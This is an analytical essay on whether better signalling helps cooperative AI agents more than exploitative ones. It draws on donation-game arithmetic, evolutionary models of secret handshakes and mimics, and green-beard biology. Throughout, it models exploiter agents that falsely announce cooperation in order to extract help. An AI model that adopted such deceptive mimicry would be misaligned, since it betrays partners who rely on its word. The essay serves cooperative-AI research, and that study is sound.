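# Does better signalling help cooperative AI agents more than exploitative ones?

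## The question and the ideas it rests on

A signal is an act or trait that an agent produces because it changes what others believe or do. Animals signal to mates and rivals, and job applicants signal to employers. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for someone, often by dealing with other programs, and they now signal to one another, mostly in ordinary language. Researchers who want these agents to cooperate have asked whether better signalling would help. They have not settled the question, because trustworthy and untrustworthy agents seem to use similar skills to win trust.

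Suppose two AI agents from different companies meet once. Each can help the other by giving up some of its own payoff, and each can first announce "I will cooperate". One may be a cooperator, which helps partners it expects to help it, and the other may be an exploiter, which takes help and does not return it. If both get better at announcing, the more convincing announcement brings more help to either of them, so we need to compare their gains. An ability has *asymmetric benefit* if cooperators gain relative to exploiters when every agent gets more of it. The definition includes every agent because training methods spread, and a developer who publishes one has little control over who uses it.

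### Where the question comes from

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that tries to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) group what cooperation needs under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also worry that coercion, which they define as getting something from another through threats or force, uses many of the same capabilities. An agent that understands what its partner wants also understands that partner's weak points, and one that can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat. To cooperate with partners whose interests partly conflict with its own, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to spot deception in the messages it receives. Both abilities are also useful for coercion.

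So they asked which capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation, as opposed to coercion, and their first example was signalling. In a single hedged sentence, they called skill at cheap talk "plausibly cooperation-biased", since a receiver can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. (Cheap talk means messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind no one, and that the receiver cannot check on arrival.) They also listed other advances that might serve honesty more than deception: trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify observations, and norms against lying. These change the conditions under which agents talk, so an agent could benefit from all four without becoming any better at talking.

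Clifton and Martin (2022) gave a talk, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, in a seminar series of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. They argued that the Foundation should favour skills that robustly improve social welfare over skills that are "dangerously dual-use", meaning useful for harm as well as good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They added that nobody can know whether progress is differential without first defining and measuring cooperative intelligence, and they presented early work on both.

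*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) later applied this idea to choosing a test for AI systems. The board game Diplomacy normally has one winner, so a skilled player is likely to spend much of its effort deceiving and undermining the others. A system that improves at the game may mostly have become better at this. The paper therefore proposes a variant in which playing well depends more on abilities that promote cooperation among all the players.

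The Cooperative AI Foundation took up the advice in its mission statement, which prioritises capabilities that raise welfare across a wide range of environments over those that also serve deception and manipulation. But according to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the foundation's curriculum, essentially all capabilities that give an agent influence over others are dual-use, and it is not yet clear what differential progress would look like in this field. This need not contradict the "cooperation-biased" suggestion, because an ability can help both cooperative and exploitative agents but help one kind more.

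C Tilli (2024), who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, recalls in *Cooperative AI* first reading the list of cooperative capabilities and thinking that it sounded dangerous, because deception, manipulation and extortion require the same ones. Tilli still thinks so, but argues that other developers are building these capabilities anyway, so the field's job is to study them and work out which to favour. There is little evidence to guide that work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) describes deception and manipulation between AI agents as under-explored, and the Foundation has scheduled a seminar for 5 November 2026 on agents' capabilities for persuading, deceiving and coercing each other.

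### The game

We can compare gains numerically using the donation game, in which each of two agents chooses whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* = 1 and raises the partner's by *b* = 3. The table shows one agent's payoffs; the partner's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2 | −1 |
| Agent refuses | 3 | 0 |

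This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, refusing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dafoe and colleagues use the same game with payoffs half as large.

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will help with probability *p*. It expects 3*p* − 1 from helping and 3*p* from refusing. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so nothing the agent hears about its partner's plans can give helping the higher expected payoff. Dafoe and colleagues therefore say that no improvement in communication would get two players who care only about these payoffs to cooperate. A cooperator in this game must have some reason to help that is not in the payoff table, such as its training, its owner's instructions or a disposition to return help.

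By the same arithmetic, a message that raises the partner's chance of helping by ten percentage points is worth 0.3 to the sender, whether the sender then helps or refuses. Any difference in how much signalling benefits cooperators and exploiters must therefore come from who can get others to believe them, how often, and how much payoff they give up to do so.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, cooperating is a player's best choice if the other player cooperates and the worse choice if the other doesn't. If a player announces "stag" and its partner believes it, the partner will hunt stag, and the player then does best to hunt stag too, so talk alone can be enough to bring about cooperation.

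One objection to using the prisoner's dilemma to study AI is that it is overused. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, also by Tilli, makes roughly this complaint about experiments. The classic games are very simple, descriptions of them are probably in the training data, and a language model that cooperates in one may do so because it is bad at strategy, not because it is safe. I would treat these points as a warning about evidence from such experiments.

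This report uses the game only to track who gains what. Assuming that agents meet only once is also a simplification, but it is less artificial for software than for people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, part of its guidelines for applicants, warns against simply applying human reputation systems to AI agents, because operators can clone an agent and an agent has no lasting biological identity for a reputation to attach to.

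### Honest signals, mimics and bluffs

A signal is honest if it tracks what receivers take it to show, whatever the sender intends. Leaving intention out avoids an argument about whether AI systems have any. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also leaves intention out of its definition of deception, which it borrows from the study of animals. It counts a signal as deceptive when the signal gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. By this definition, a language model that garbles a date and gains nothing from the reader's mistake has made an error but has not deceived anyone.

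A mimic is an exploiter that sends the cooperators' signal to get help. In the donation game it announces "I will cooperate" and collects 3 from any partner that believes it, but does not cooperate itself. A bluff is a false signal about the sender's strength or resolve, meant to make the other side back down. An example is a threat to walk out of a negotiation when the sender needs a deal. An otherwise cooperative agent may bluff when it haggles over how to divide a gain.

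Cheap talk always has a stable outcome, called the babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. A sender has no reason to match its words to its plans if receivers ignore every announcement, and receivers lose nothing by ignoring words that don't match the sender's plans. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so babbling persists even between agents that would both benefit from communicating. While it persists, better signalling helps no one. Babbling is hard to escape in the donation game because every agent wants its partner to help. If the words "I will cooperate" brought more help than other words, cooperators and exploiters alike would send them, and the words would no longer distinguish the two. Biologists have proposed a way out in the handicap principle, Amotz Zahavi's claim that signals are reliable because sending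 them leaves the sender worse off, but making an announcement does not.

### What "better at signalling" covers

The Foundation separates capability, what an agent can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. Tilli gives the example of an agent that can deceive but hardly ever does. Asymmetric benefit is a property of capabilities. Assessing it means taking the mix of cooperators and exploiters as given and considering what happens when all of them become more able. A developer can also work on the propensities of its own agents, but that does not change the unfamiliar agents they will meet. Tilli cautions that current models behave well mainly because they are fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, so their behaviour is little guide to that of future agents with other training.

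"Signalling ability" is itself a bundle of at least three skills:

- sending a clear true message;
- sending a convincing false one;
- reading other agents' messages, and in particular telling the true from the false.

Tilli's list of agent properties likewise has separate entries for credibility, deception and the assessment of others' trustworthiness. An exploiter has little reason to state its true plans clearly, but it benefits greatly from being able to lie about them convincingly. Skill at reading others' signals protects cooperators from exploiters that pose as cooperators, but it also helps those exploiters find gullible agents.

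It is uncertain how much the skills differ in practice. Much of what makes a message convincing, such as knowing what the listener doubts, works equally well for true and false content. Lukas Gloor, commenting on C Tilli's post, nevertheless suspects a trade-off. He compares an agent to a role-playing game character with limited points to allocate, and concludes that the AI best optimised for building trust probably cannot also be the best liar. This is a conjecture, and even if it holds for the most skilled agents, an exploiter may not need to be the best liar to succeed.

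A small calculation shows how much the third skill matters. Suppose half the agents are cooperators and half are exploiters, they are paired at random, and without messages cooperators refuse to help strangers, so everyone gets 0. Now suppose every agent announces "I will cooperate" and cooperators believe it. A cooperator gets 2 when it meets another cooperator and −1 when it meets an exploiter, an average of 0.5. An exploiter gets 3 when it meets a cooperator and 0 when it meets another exploiter, an average of 1.5. Both groups do better than they did without messages, but exploiters gain three times as much, so this improvement in signalling lacks asymmetric benefit. If cooperators could recognise every exploiter despite the identical messages, and never mistook a cooperator for one, cooperators would average 1 and exploiters 0.

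Between these extremes, if half of all agents are cooperators, the two kinds of agent do equally well when cooperators catch half the mimics. The rarer cooperators are, the larger the fraction they must catch. If cooperators make up a share *x* of all agents, the break-even fraction is 1/(1 + 2*x*), which is five in six when only one agent in ten is a cooperator.

### Three positions

The first position is that signalling favours cooperators, because they gain when others understand them and because receivers can stop listening to a channel that misleads them. The second is that it favours exploiters at least as much, because whatever makes a true message convincing also makes a false one convincing. The third is that skill at signalling does not consistently favour either, and that the outcome depends on what, if anything, keeps agents from gaining by lying.

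## The case that signalling favours cooperators

The shortest argument for this position is Dafoe and colleagues' argument about ignoring an unrewarding channel. It can be stated as an exact condition using the payoffs of the donation game.

### Receivers can ignore messages

Suppose a cooperator hears "I will cooperate" from a stranger. It can engage, which means helping, or it can walk away, in which case neither agent helps and both get 0. (In the earlier payoff table an agent could refuse and still take its partner's help. Here, walking away ends the meeting.) Engaging yields 2 if the sender is honest and −1 if the sender is a mimic. Let *p* be the share of honest agents among those that send the message. On average, engaging then yields

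2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is positive only if *p* exceeds 1/3. In general, if helping costs *c* and brings the partner *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*. Where help is worth ten times what it costs, a receiver breaks even with one honest sender in ten.

The table compares a credulous receiver, which always engages, with a selective one, which engages only when this pays on average.

| Honest senders | Credulous receiver | Selective receiver |
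|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One third | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.7 | 0 |

The selective receiver never does worse on average than it would with no channel. If it spends half its time on a channel with 80% honest senders and half on one with 10%, its average payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.35 for the credulous receiver.

If every agent gets better at signalling, exploiters can at most copy the honest message perfectly. The receiver then learns nothing from the message and has to rely on the share of honest senders. If that share is below a third, the receiver walks away and the mimics gain nothing. If it is above a third, the receiver engages and comes out ahead on average, even counting its losses to mimics. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that when everyone improves at coercive skills, the gains tend to cancel, as they do when all chess players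 train harder, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this is most true of coercive skills that only transfer wealth and do not destroy anything.

The argument assumes that the receiver has a correct estimate of *p* and is free to refuse. A receiver that believes half the senders are honest when only a fifth are will engage and lose 0.4 per meeting. A receiver that wrongly believes a good channel is bad gives up everything it could have earned there. Refusal may not be possible if an agent's operator has assigned it a partner, whatever the agent thinks of that partner's messages. And ignoring a threat doesn't stop the sender from carrying it out.

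Even if both assumptions hold, cooperators can avoid losing from better signalling without gaining more than exploiters do. When half the agents are mimics and cooperators engage with everyone, cooperators average 0.5 and exploiters 1.5, as before. If new mimics keep arriving for as long as they gain from mimicry, *p* will fall towards 1/3. Just above that point, cooperators average almost nothing and exploiters about 1. So the freedom to ignore messages limits how much exploiters can take, but it doesn't put cooperators ahead. For that, cooperators need some way to meet each other more often than they would by chance, or to tell cooperators from mimics.

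### Agents that learned to listen

Dafoe and colleagues support their remark by citing one experiment, reported by Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from a numerical reward. They collected apples in two games. In Cleanup, the supply of apples depends on the agents cleaning a river, and in Harvest, the agents share a stock of apples that they can exhaust. An agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning to others or taking too many apples, but all the agents do better if none of them does this.

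At every step each agent also sent one symbol from a small set, and all the others saw it at the next step. The symbols had no meaning at the start. In the comparison condition, agents learned what to send from the apples they collected. In the main condition, senders got an extra reward for influence, which was larger the more a message changed the listener's probabilities for its next action. To measure the change, the researchers compared the listener's probabilities given the message with its probabilities without taking that message into account, which they estimated by averaging over other messages the sender could have sent.

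Jaques and colleagues argued that this would not produce manipulators, even though it is close to rewarding agents for being persuasive whether or not their messages are true. Listeners could ignore messages, and they learned how to act only from the apples they collected themselves. A listener would therefore learn to respond to a message only if responding got it more apples.

The results mostly fit this argument. Agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of the training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting rewarded senders' messages only for influence, not for apples. Listeners were selective, and a sender's influence rose above its own average in fewer than one step in ten. Over 100 training runs with different settings and random starts, agents influenced more often by messages also tended to earn more themselves, with a correlation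 of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the runs used different settings, and a setting that helps an agent learn well could raise both its earnings and its responsiveness to messages. The experiment supports the claim that listening can benefit the listener even when senders aim only to have an effect. It does not establish that cooperators gain more, because it included no separate group of exploiters to compare them with.

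Jaques and colleagues point out a further limit themselves. Their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence over time, and they say this may not hold when agents meet only once. The comparison condition matters too. Agents without the influence reward hardly coordinated through their messages at all, which is what the babbling equilibrium would lead one to expect. Their listeners were equally free to ignore bad messages, but there were almost no good ones to hear. (Whether today's language-model agents use that freedom sensibly is a separate empirical matter.)

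### The secret handshake

A cooperator among exploiters gains little from being free to ignore messages, since the best it can do is walk away every time. Evolutionary game theorists have studied how it might do better, using models in which strategies that earn more become more common, as they would if successful animals had more offspring or if people copied successful software. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) introduced what he called the secret handshake, a new signal that lets rare cooperators recognise one another and cooperate only among themselves.

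In a donation game where every agent refuses to help, everyone earns 0. Nobody uses or reacts to a particular signal, such as the word "heron". Then a few newcomers join who say "heron" at the start of each meeting, help any partner that also says it, and refuse everyone else.

Newcomers help only agents that give the signal, so when one meets an old exploiter, neither helps and both get 0. When two newcomers meet, they help each other and get 2 each. If newcomers make up a share *e* of all agents, they average 2*e* while the exploiters average 0. Newcomers are ahead however rare they are, and their lead grows as they spread, from 0.02 when they are one agent in a hundred to 0.2 when they are one in ten and 1 when they are half.

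Without the signal, the same newcomers would fail, because a cooperator that helps everyone always scores 1 less than the exploiters. The handshake supports the position better than the ignorable channel does, because it puts cooperators ahead of exploiters instead of only protecting them from loss.

The invasion starts slowly, since a rare newcomer seldom meets another, and bad luck could wipe out the first few. It also depends on the signal barely reducing the sender's payoff. If saying "heron" lowered that payoff by 0.1 per meeting, newcomers would average 2*e* − 0.1 and earn less than the exploiters until they made up 5% of the population.

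The handshake also requires an unused signal. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, review the literature that followed Robson and describe two ways the handshake can fail. The existing population may already use every available message, or it may respond to a new message in a way that leaves the newcomers worse off. Later theorists got round these problems with extra assumptions, such as a penalty for complicated strategies. Agents that communicate in ordinary language are unlikely to run out of unused phrases, so a shortage of signals is probably a smaller problem for them than for agents in a model with two or three messages.

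Cooperators also don't have to agree on one handshake in advance. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2018), in *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals*, analysed a population in which every agent cooperates with senders of its own message and defects against the rest. The message that is most common at the start takes over, because its senders meet the most agents willing to help them. A population that begins as many small cooperating groups therefore becomes one large group. They also prove that all cooperators eventually disappear if every message has some exploiters among its senders.

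How long the handshake works depends on the game. Robson's main example was a coordination game, in which the players want to match each other's choices, and the stag hunt works in the same way. Suppose everyone has settled on hunting alone, which is safe but has a lower payoff than hunting stag together. Newcomers will spread if they use a signal to recognise each other, hunt stag together and otherwise hunt alone. After that, nobody gains by copying the signal and then hunting alone. Robson concluded that such a newcomer can destroy any stable outcome that has a lower payoff than another stable outcome. For the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, he claimed only that the population reaches the better outcome "temporarily but not permanently", because mimics can copy the handshake. When the same players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, he thought his argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation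 "ultimately inevitable". Repetition makes cooperation stable once it is common, and the handshake could make it common.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports a similar split in a model where signals are not free. In the stag hunt, cooperation rose quickly until nearly all agents cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but never became more common than defection, and in most meetings one agent cooperated while the other defected.

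Defenders of the position can reply that mimics don't win permanently either. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) observe that after mimics have spoiled one handshake, cooperators with a different one can invade. In their model, as mutations become very rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average. In the 2001 published version, they claim only "a positive fraction of the time". Both results are more cooperation than a population without signals would achieve in this game.

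Heller and Mohlin applied the handshake to agents that differ in their skill at deception. In their model, an agent with more cognitive ability sometimes deceives a less able one completely, but greater ability also carries a larger deduction from the agent's payoff. Agents of equal ability see each other's preferences and cannot deceive one another. Heller and Mohlin proved that in almost all games of this kind a stable population must play efficiently, meaning that every pair gets the largest total payoff available. In the donation game, the efficient outcome is mutual help, with a total payoff of 4. Their reasoning follows Robson's: if the most able agents treated each other badly, a newcomer with the same ability could copy their behaviour towards everyone else, cooperate with its own kind and get a higher payoff.

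In this model, a population of exploiters is unstable even when deception is reliable and takes little effort. Mutual help is stable only if the gain from cheating, which is 1 in the donation game, is smaller than a measure of the effort deception takes. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that equally able agents can see each other's preferences, which real agents would need some way of doing.

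### Recognising cooperators

Robert Frank, an economist, argued that people can recognise honest partners by their emotions. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, reconstructs the argument. Emotions such as sympathy keep some people from cheating a partner even when nobody could punish them, and these emotions show in posture, breathing, sweat and the muscles of the face. If others can read these signs even roughly, honest people can choose honest partners. In the donation game, honest people then earn 2 from each other, while the dishonest, left with one another, earn 0. Honest people pass up safe chances to cheat, but they gain more from the partners they attract than they lose.

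Reading the signs takes effort. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank expected more scrutiny of others to evolve where meeting a cheat does more harm.

A version of this in the donation game shows what happens if the signs are reliable. Suppose that checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.2 and always exposes an exploiter, and let *x* be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator that checks averages 2*x* − 0.2, and one that trusts everybody averages 3*x* − 1, so checking is better when *x* is below 80%. In that range exploiters find no victims and earn 0, so cooperators spread if they start above 10%, the point above which checking earns more than 0. Above 80%, cooperators do better by trusting everybody, so they stop checking. Exploiters then average 3*x* and spread. The population settles at about 80% cooperators.

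If checking becomes easier for everyone, so that it lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.05, the population settles at about 95% cooperators, even when they start at a share as low as 2.5%. A general improvement in reading signals thus leaves more cooperators and fewer exploiters. Of all the arguments for the position, this one comes closest to showing that a signalling skill favours cooperators because of what the skill does rather than because of a favourable starting point.

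The case depends on the signs being hard to fake. Koliofotis concedes to Frank's critics that his formal model doesn't explain why they would be. The model includes cooperators that look honest and defectors that look dishonest, but it leaves out defectors that look honest. Adding them would drive cooperation to extinction. Biologists call a mark of this kind a green beard. A gene, or a set of linked genes, produces the visible mark, the ability to recognise it and the habit of helping whoever bears it. Green beards tend not to last, because a mutation can remove the helping and leave the mark.

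Koliofotis thinks Frank's wider theory survives the objection even though the model does not. In the theory, a single emotion causes both the honest behaviour and the outward sign. A mutation that removed the emotion would also remove the sign, so a mutant could not keep the sign without the honest behaviour. This is a good reply if the emotion is the only way to produce the sign, but that is a claim about human bodies, which game theory can't establish.

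Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested a weaker claim in an experiment published in 1993. Participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes. They knew that a prisoner's dilemma would follow, and they could make each other non-binding promises about it. They then predicted what the others would do, and did so more accurately than chance.

The advance notice matters because a person who plans to defect and knows that the game is coming has a reason to seem trustworthy. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) note that much of the evidence for accurate first impressions comes from situations in which people have little reason to deceive. They also report three studies that replicate the experiment. Brosig (2002) still found better-than-chance accuracy after excluding predictions about participants who had said that they would defect, which suggests that the predictions do not succeed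 only because some defectors announce their plans.

These experiments show that people give away something about their intentions in conversation, but not that emotion is what gives them away, because the participants could hear each other's promises as well as see each other's faces. Volunteers with half an hour to make an impression may also be much worse at hiding their plans than someone who deceives people for a living.

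"Better than chance" can also mean a very small advantage, and the threshold of 1/3 gives an idea of how large it has to be. Suppose a reader accepts a fraction *h* of the cooperators it meets and a fraction *f* of the exploiters. Engaging with those it accepts pays on average if cooperators make up more than a third of them, which works out as

*h*/*f* > (1 − *x*)/(2*x*).

If a quarter of all agents are cooperators, the reader has to accept cooperators more than 1.5 times as often as exploiters. An ordinary judge of character seems able to do that. If only one agent in ten is a cooperator, the ratio has to exceed 4.5. For example, a reader who accepts nine in ten cooperators and two in ten exploiters would only break even.

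## The case that signalling favours exploiters at least as much

In Frank's argument, cooperators get better at reading honest faces while exploiters get no better at faking them. If every agent improves, exploiters will also get better at seeming honest. Dafoe and colleagues thought that skill at cheap talk might favour cooperation, but they concede that learning to cooperate can be hard to separate from learning to coerce and compete.

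An agent that learns to reassure doubtful partners by signalling learns what they worry about and which statements settle those worries. It can use this knowledge whether or not it intends to do what it says. So an exploiter may not need separate training in deception, because it can learn from the same examples as a cooperator and then not give the help it promised.

In 1978, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued more generally that natural selection favours animal signals that make the receiver act in the sender's interest, whether or not the receiver benefits. They described signalling as manipulation, while many of their colleagues thought of it as a way to share information for the benefit of both sides. A cuckoo chick, for instance, begs so effectively that a much smaller bird of another species keeps feeding it.

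Receivers evolve too, and those that respond to harmful signals leave fewer offspring. But responding to a signal can persist despite many lies if it is beneficial on average. At the earlier threshold of one-third in the donation game, receivers do better by responding than by ignoring every message as long as there are fewer than two lies for each true message. If help is worth ten times what the helper gives up, the limit rises to nine. Receivers therefore have reason to tolerate more lying when cooperation is more valuable.

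### How mimics spread

The secret handshake put rare cooperators ahead of exploiters because no exploiter used the new signal. Suppose some exploiters start saying "heron" too. Let *x* be the share of all agents that say the word and help others that say it, and *m* the share that say it and help nobody. The rest are the old exploiters, which don't say it and get no help.

An honest signaller earns 2 when it meets another honest signaller and loses 1 when it meets a mimic, so it averages 2*x* − *m*. A mimic collects 3 from each honest signaller it meets and nothing from anyone else, so it averages 3*x*. The mimics' lead is

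3*x* − (2*x* − *m*) = *x* + *m*,

which is positive for every mixture. It equals the chance of meeting someone who says "heron", multiplied by the 1 that an honest signaller gives up by helping.

| Honest signallers | Mimics | Average payoff, honest | Average payoff, mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 5% | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.70 | 2.70 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 1.20 |
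| 10% | 90% | −0.70 | 0.30 |

Honest signallers still do better than the old exploiters, which earn 0, as long as there are fewer than two mimics per honest signaller. Above that ratio, honest signallers would do better to ignore the word. That would stop their losses but also end the cooperation the word made possible.

Mimics also spread much faster than the newcomers who use the handshake. In the standard model of how strategies spread, a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. The newcomers need about 54 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to 99%, because at first they rarely meet each other. Mimics that enter the resulting population make the same climb in about 9 units, because they earn one point more than the newcomers from the start.

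These figures hold only if mimics always pass as cooperators. If a mimic passes in only a fraction *s* of its meetings, a rare mimic among cooperators averages 3*s* while the cooperators average nearly 2, so mimics spread only if *s* exceeds two-thirds. Suppose a new training method makes every agent more convincing and raises *s* from 50% to 70%. Cooperators that already recognised one another every time gain nothing, but the mimics' average rises from 1.5 to 2.1, so they spread instead of dying out.

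This is the simplest way an improvement for everybody could help exploiters most. Being more convincing helps cooperators only in meetings where others would otherwise have wrongly doubted them, and there may be few of these left. The example assumes that detection does not improve as much as signalling. If the same training also made agents better at spotting mimics, *s* might fall instead.

### Green beards and falsebeards

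The same problem arises in biology with green beards, which are marks that let bearers of a gene recognise and help one another. The evolutionary theorist William Hamilton introduced the idea as a thought experiment. A *falsebeard* is a mimic that has the mark but does not help. Wu and Han (2026) write in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* that biologists have generally thought green beards improbable, partly because one gene would have to do so much and partly because falsebeards could easily invade.

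A green beard can also stop working without any cheating. Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues point out in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard’ locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017) that a successful green beard should spread until every individual has it. The mark then no longer distinguishes one individual from another.

Researchers have nevertheless found several genes that come close. One pair is in the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells live separately until they starve, then gather into a single body. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. A strain can cheat by supplying more than its share of the spores and less than its share of the stalk. The cells recognise partners using two neighbouring genes. The gene *tgrC1* produces the mark, a protein on the cell's surface, and *tgrB1* produces the receptor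 that detects it. Both genes come in many versions, and the cells develop normally only if mark and receptor match.

Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, made the receptor always active in some cells and deleted its gene in others. Cells with the always-active receptor tended to join the stalk, and normal cells mixed with them made about 24% more spores than normal cells did on their own. The cells without the receptor still had the mark, which in effect made them falsebeards. In an equal mix with normal cells, they largely stayed out of the stalk and made more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells' output fell by 24%.

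The mark gave these cheats access to their victims. When the researchers repeated the test with two versions of *tgrC1*, receptorless cells cheated only on partners whose version matched their own. Cells lacking both the receptor and the mark did not cheat.

Still, the receptorless cells were worse off than the mimics in the donation game, which always earn more than the agents they exploit. Fewer than 3% of them became spores when they weren't mixed with other cells. When mixed with the cells whose receptor was always active, they gained from their victims but still made fewer spores, about 1.4 million compared with 3.1 million. Losing the receptor removes the altruism but also damages the cell's own development. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues therefore call the cheating "partial".

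In fission yeast, the gene *gsf2* produces a surface protein that binds to sugars on other cells. In acidic surroundings, cells with the gene stick together in clumps that protect them. Making the protein slows growth when there is no acid, so a cell could gain by leaving other cells to make it. Wu and Han tested this by mixing producers with cells whose copy of the gene they had deleted. In mild acid, the non-producers held back the producers, which made up half of the mix but reached significantly less than half the density they reached when grown alone.

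The burden was not enough for the non-producers to take over. Producers stick mainly to one another, and within 36 hours they made up more than 80% of the cells in the clumps and less than 20% of the free-floating ones. When non-producers started at about 1% of cells, they kept roughly that share in normal conditions, but their share fell in acid.

Wu and Han add that these cells are not falsebeards, because they lack the mark and get into clumps by chance. The experiment therefore shows producers holding off freeloaders that cannot imitate them, which is easier than holding off mimics. The clumps may also be less exclusive in nature. Wu and Han ran the competitions with an engineered strain whose gene they could switch on, but when they looked at clumps of ordinary cells under a microscope, they found many non-producers inside.

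### Tying the mark to the behaviour

In the yeast, a single protein provides the mark, the means of recognition and the help, so a mutation that removes the help will probably remove the mark as well. In the amoeba, separate genes encode the mark and the receptor. These genes sit next to each other, so offspring tend to inherit them together, but a mutation can still create a new cheat by disabling the receptor and leaving the mark.

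Trubenová and Hager (2019), in *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*, calculated how closely mark and behaviour must go together for altruism to evolve at all. In their model, unrelated individuals form random groups of *N*, and each becomes more helpful the more of the mark its companions show. If the mark and the tendency to help are equally variable, altruism increases when the correlation between them exceeds

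cost / ((*N* − 1) × benefit × responsiveness),

where responsiveness is how strongly the mark brings out help. With groups of 15, equal cost and benefit, and a responsiveness of 1, the threshold is 1/14, or about 0.07. If responsiveness drops to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.71. At 0.05 it is above 1, so altruism cannot evolve however closely the two go together.

A loose connection may thus be enough to get altruism started, but it does not make altruism safe later on. Trubenová and Hager let simulated populations evolve for 500 generations and then added one cheat with a strong mark and little tendency to help. How often the cheat's descendants took over did not visibly depend on the correlation at the start. By then only one genetic type was left in each population, so the original correlation no longer existed. (The altruists in this model help everyone in their group equally, so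 they could not have singled out the cheat anyway.)

An ordinary message has no such connection to behaviour. If a developer removes an agent's disposition to help, the agent can still produce the words "I will cooperate".

### Moving to new signals

Cooperators can respond to mimicry by switching to a new signal. Trubenová and Hager describe a 2006 model by Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen in which beards come in many colours and altruists help only those with their own colour. When colour and altruism were tightly connected, one colour took over, and altruist numbers crashed once cheats appeared. When the connection was looser, several colours survived. Cheats could make one colour unreliable, but altruists with another colour then replaced them, in a cycle that might go on indefinitely.

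Wild amoebae seem to have enough variety for this. Gruenheit and colleagues studied 20 *Dictyostelium* strains from one area of North Carolina and found 18 versions of each of the two recognition genes. When they mixed strains in pairs on sand, 167 of 207 pairs sorted themselves at least partly into separate bodies. Strains with more similar recognition genes separated less, while similarity across the whole genome made no significant difference. The experiment shows that the marks guide the choice of partners, but it included no falsebeards, so the claim that the marks also keep cooperators ahead of them is an inference from theory.

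Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, worked out when cooperators win this race. In their model, each agent has one of *K* tags and either helps everybody with the same tag or helps nobody. Agents tend to copy others that earn more, and occasionally an agent changes its behaviour, tag or both at random.

A typical history begins with cooperators that all have a red tag. Red defectors appear and replace them. Eventually some agent becomes a cooperator with a blue tag. The new tag doesn't change its payoff while it is alone. But if a few more blue cooperators happen to appear, they help one another, earn more than the red defectors and take over, and then blue defectors appear.

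Let *u* be the rate at which agents change their behaviour but keep their tag, and *v* the rate at which they change both. Changes of the behaviour alone turn cooperators into mimics, while changes of both can start new handshakes. Traulsen and Nowak found that cooperators outnumber defectors on average over time if

*b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/*v*.

In the donation game *b*/*c* is 3, so agents must change both at once more often than they change behaviour alone.

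If all changes are equally likely, there is one way for an agent to change only its behaviour and there are *K* − 1 ways to change both. The condition becomes

*b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

With two tags, the donation game is exactly at the threshold, and with three, cooperators are ahead. If the recipient gains only 1.2 times what the helper gives up, cooperators need more than 11 tags. With very many tags, they are ahead whenever the recipient gains more than the helper gives up.

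This is a serious reply to the mimicry argument, because having more distinguishable signals is an improvement in signalling, and in this model it favours cooperators. Mimics still earn more than the cooperators whose tag they share, and cooperators do well on average only because they can start again under a different tag.

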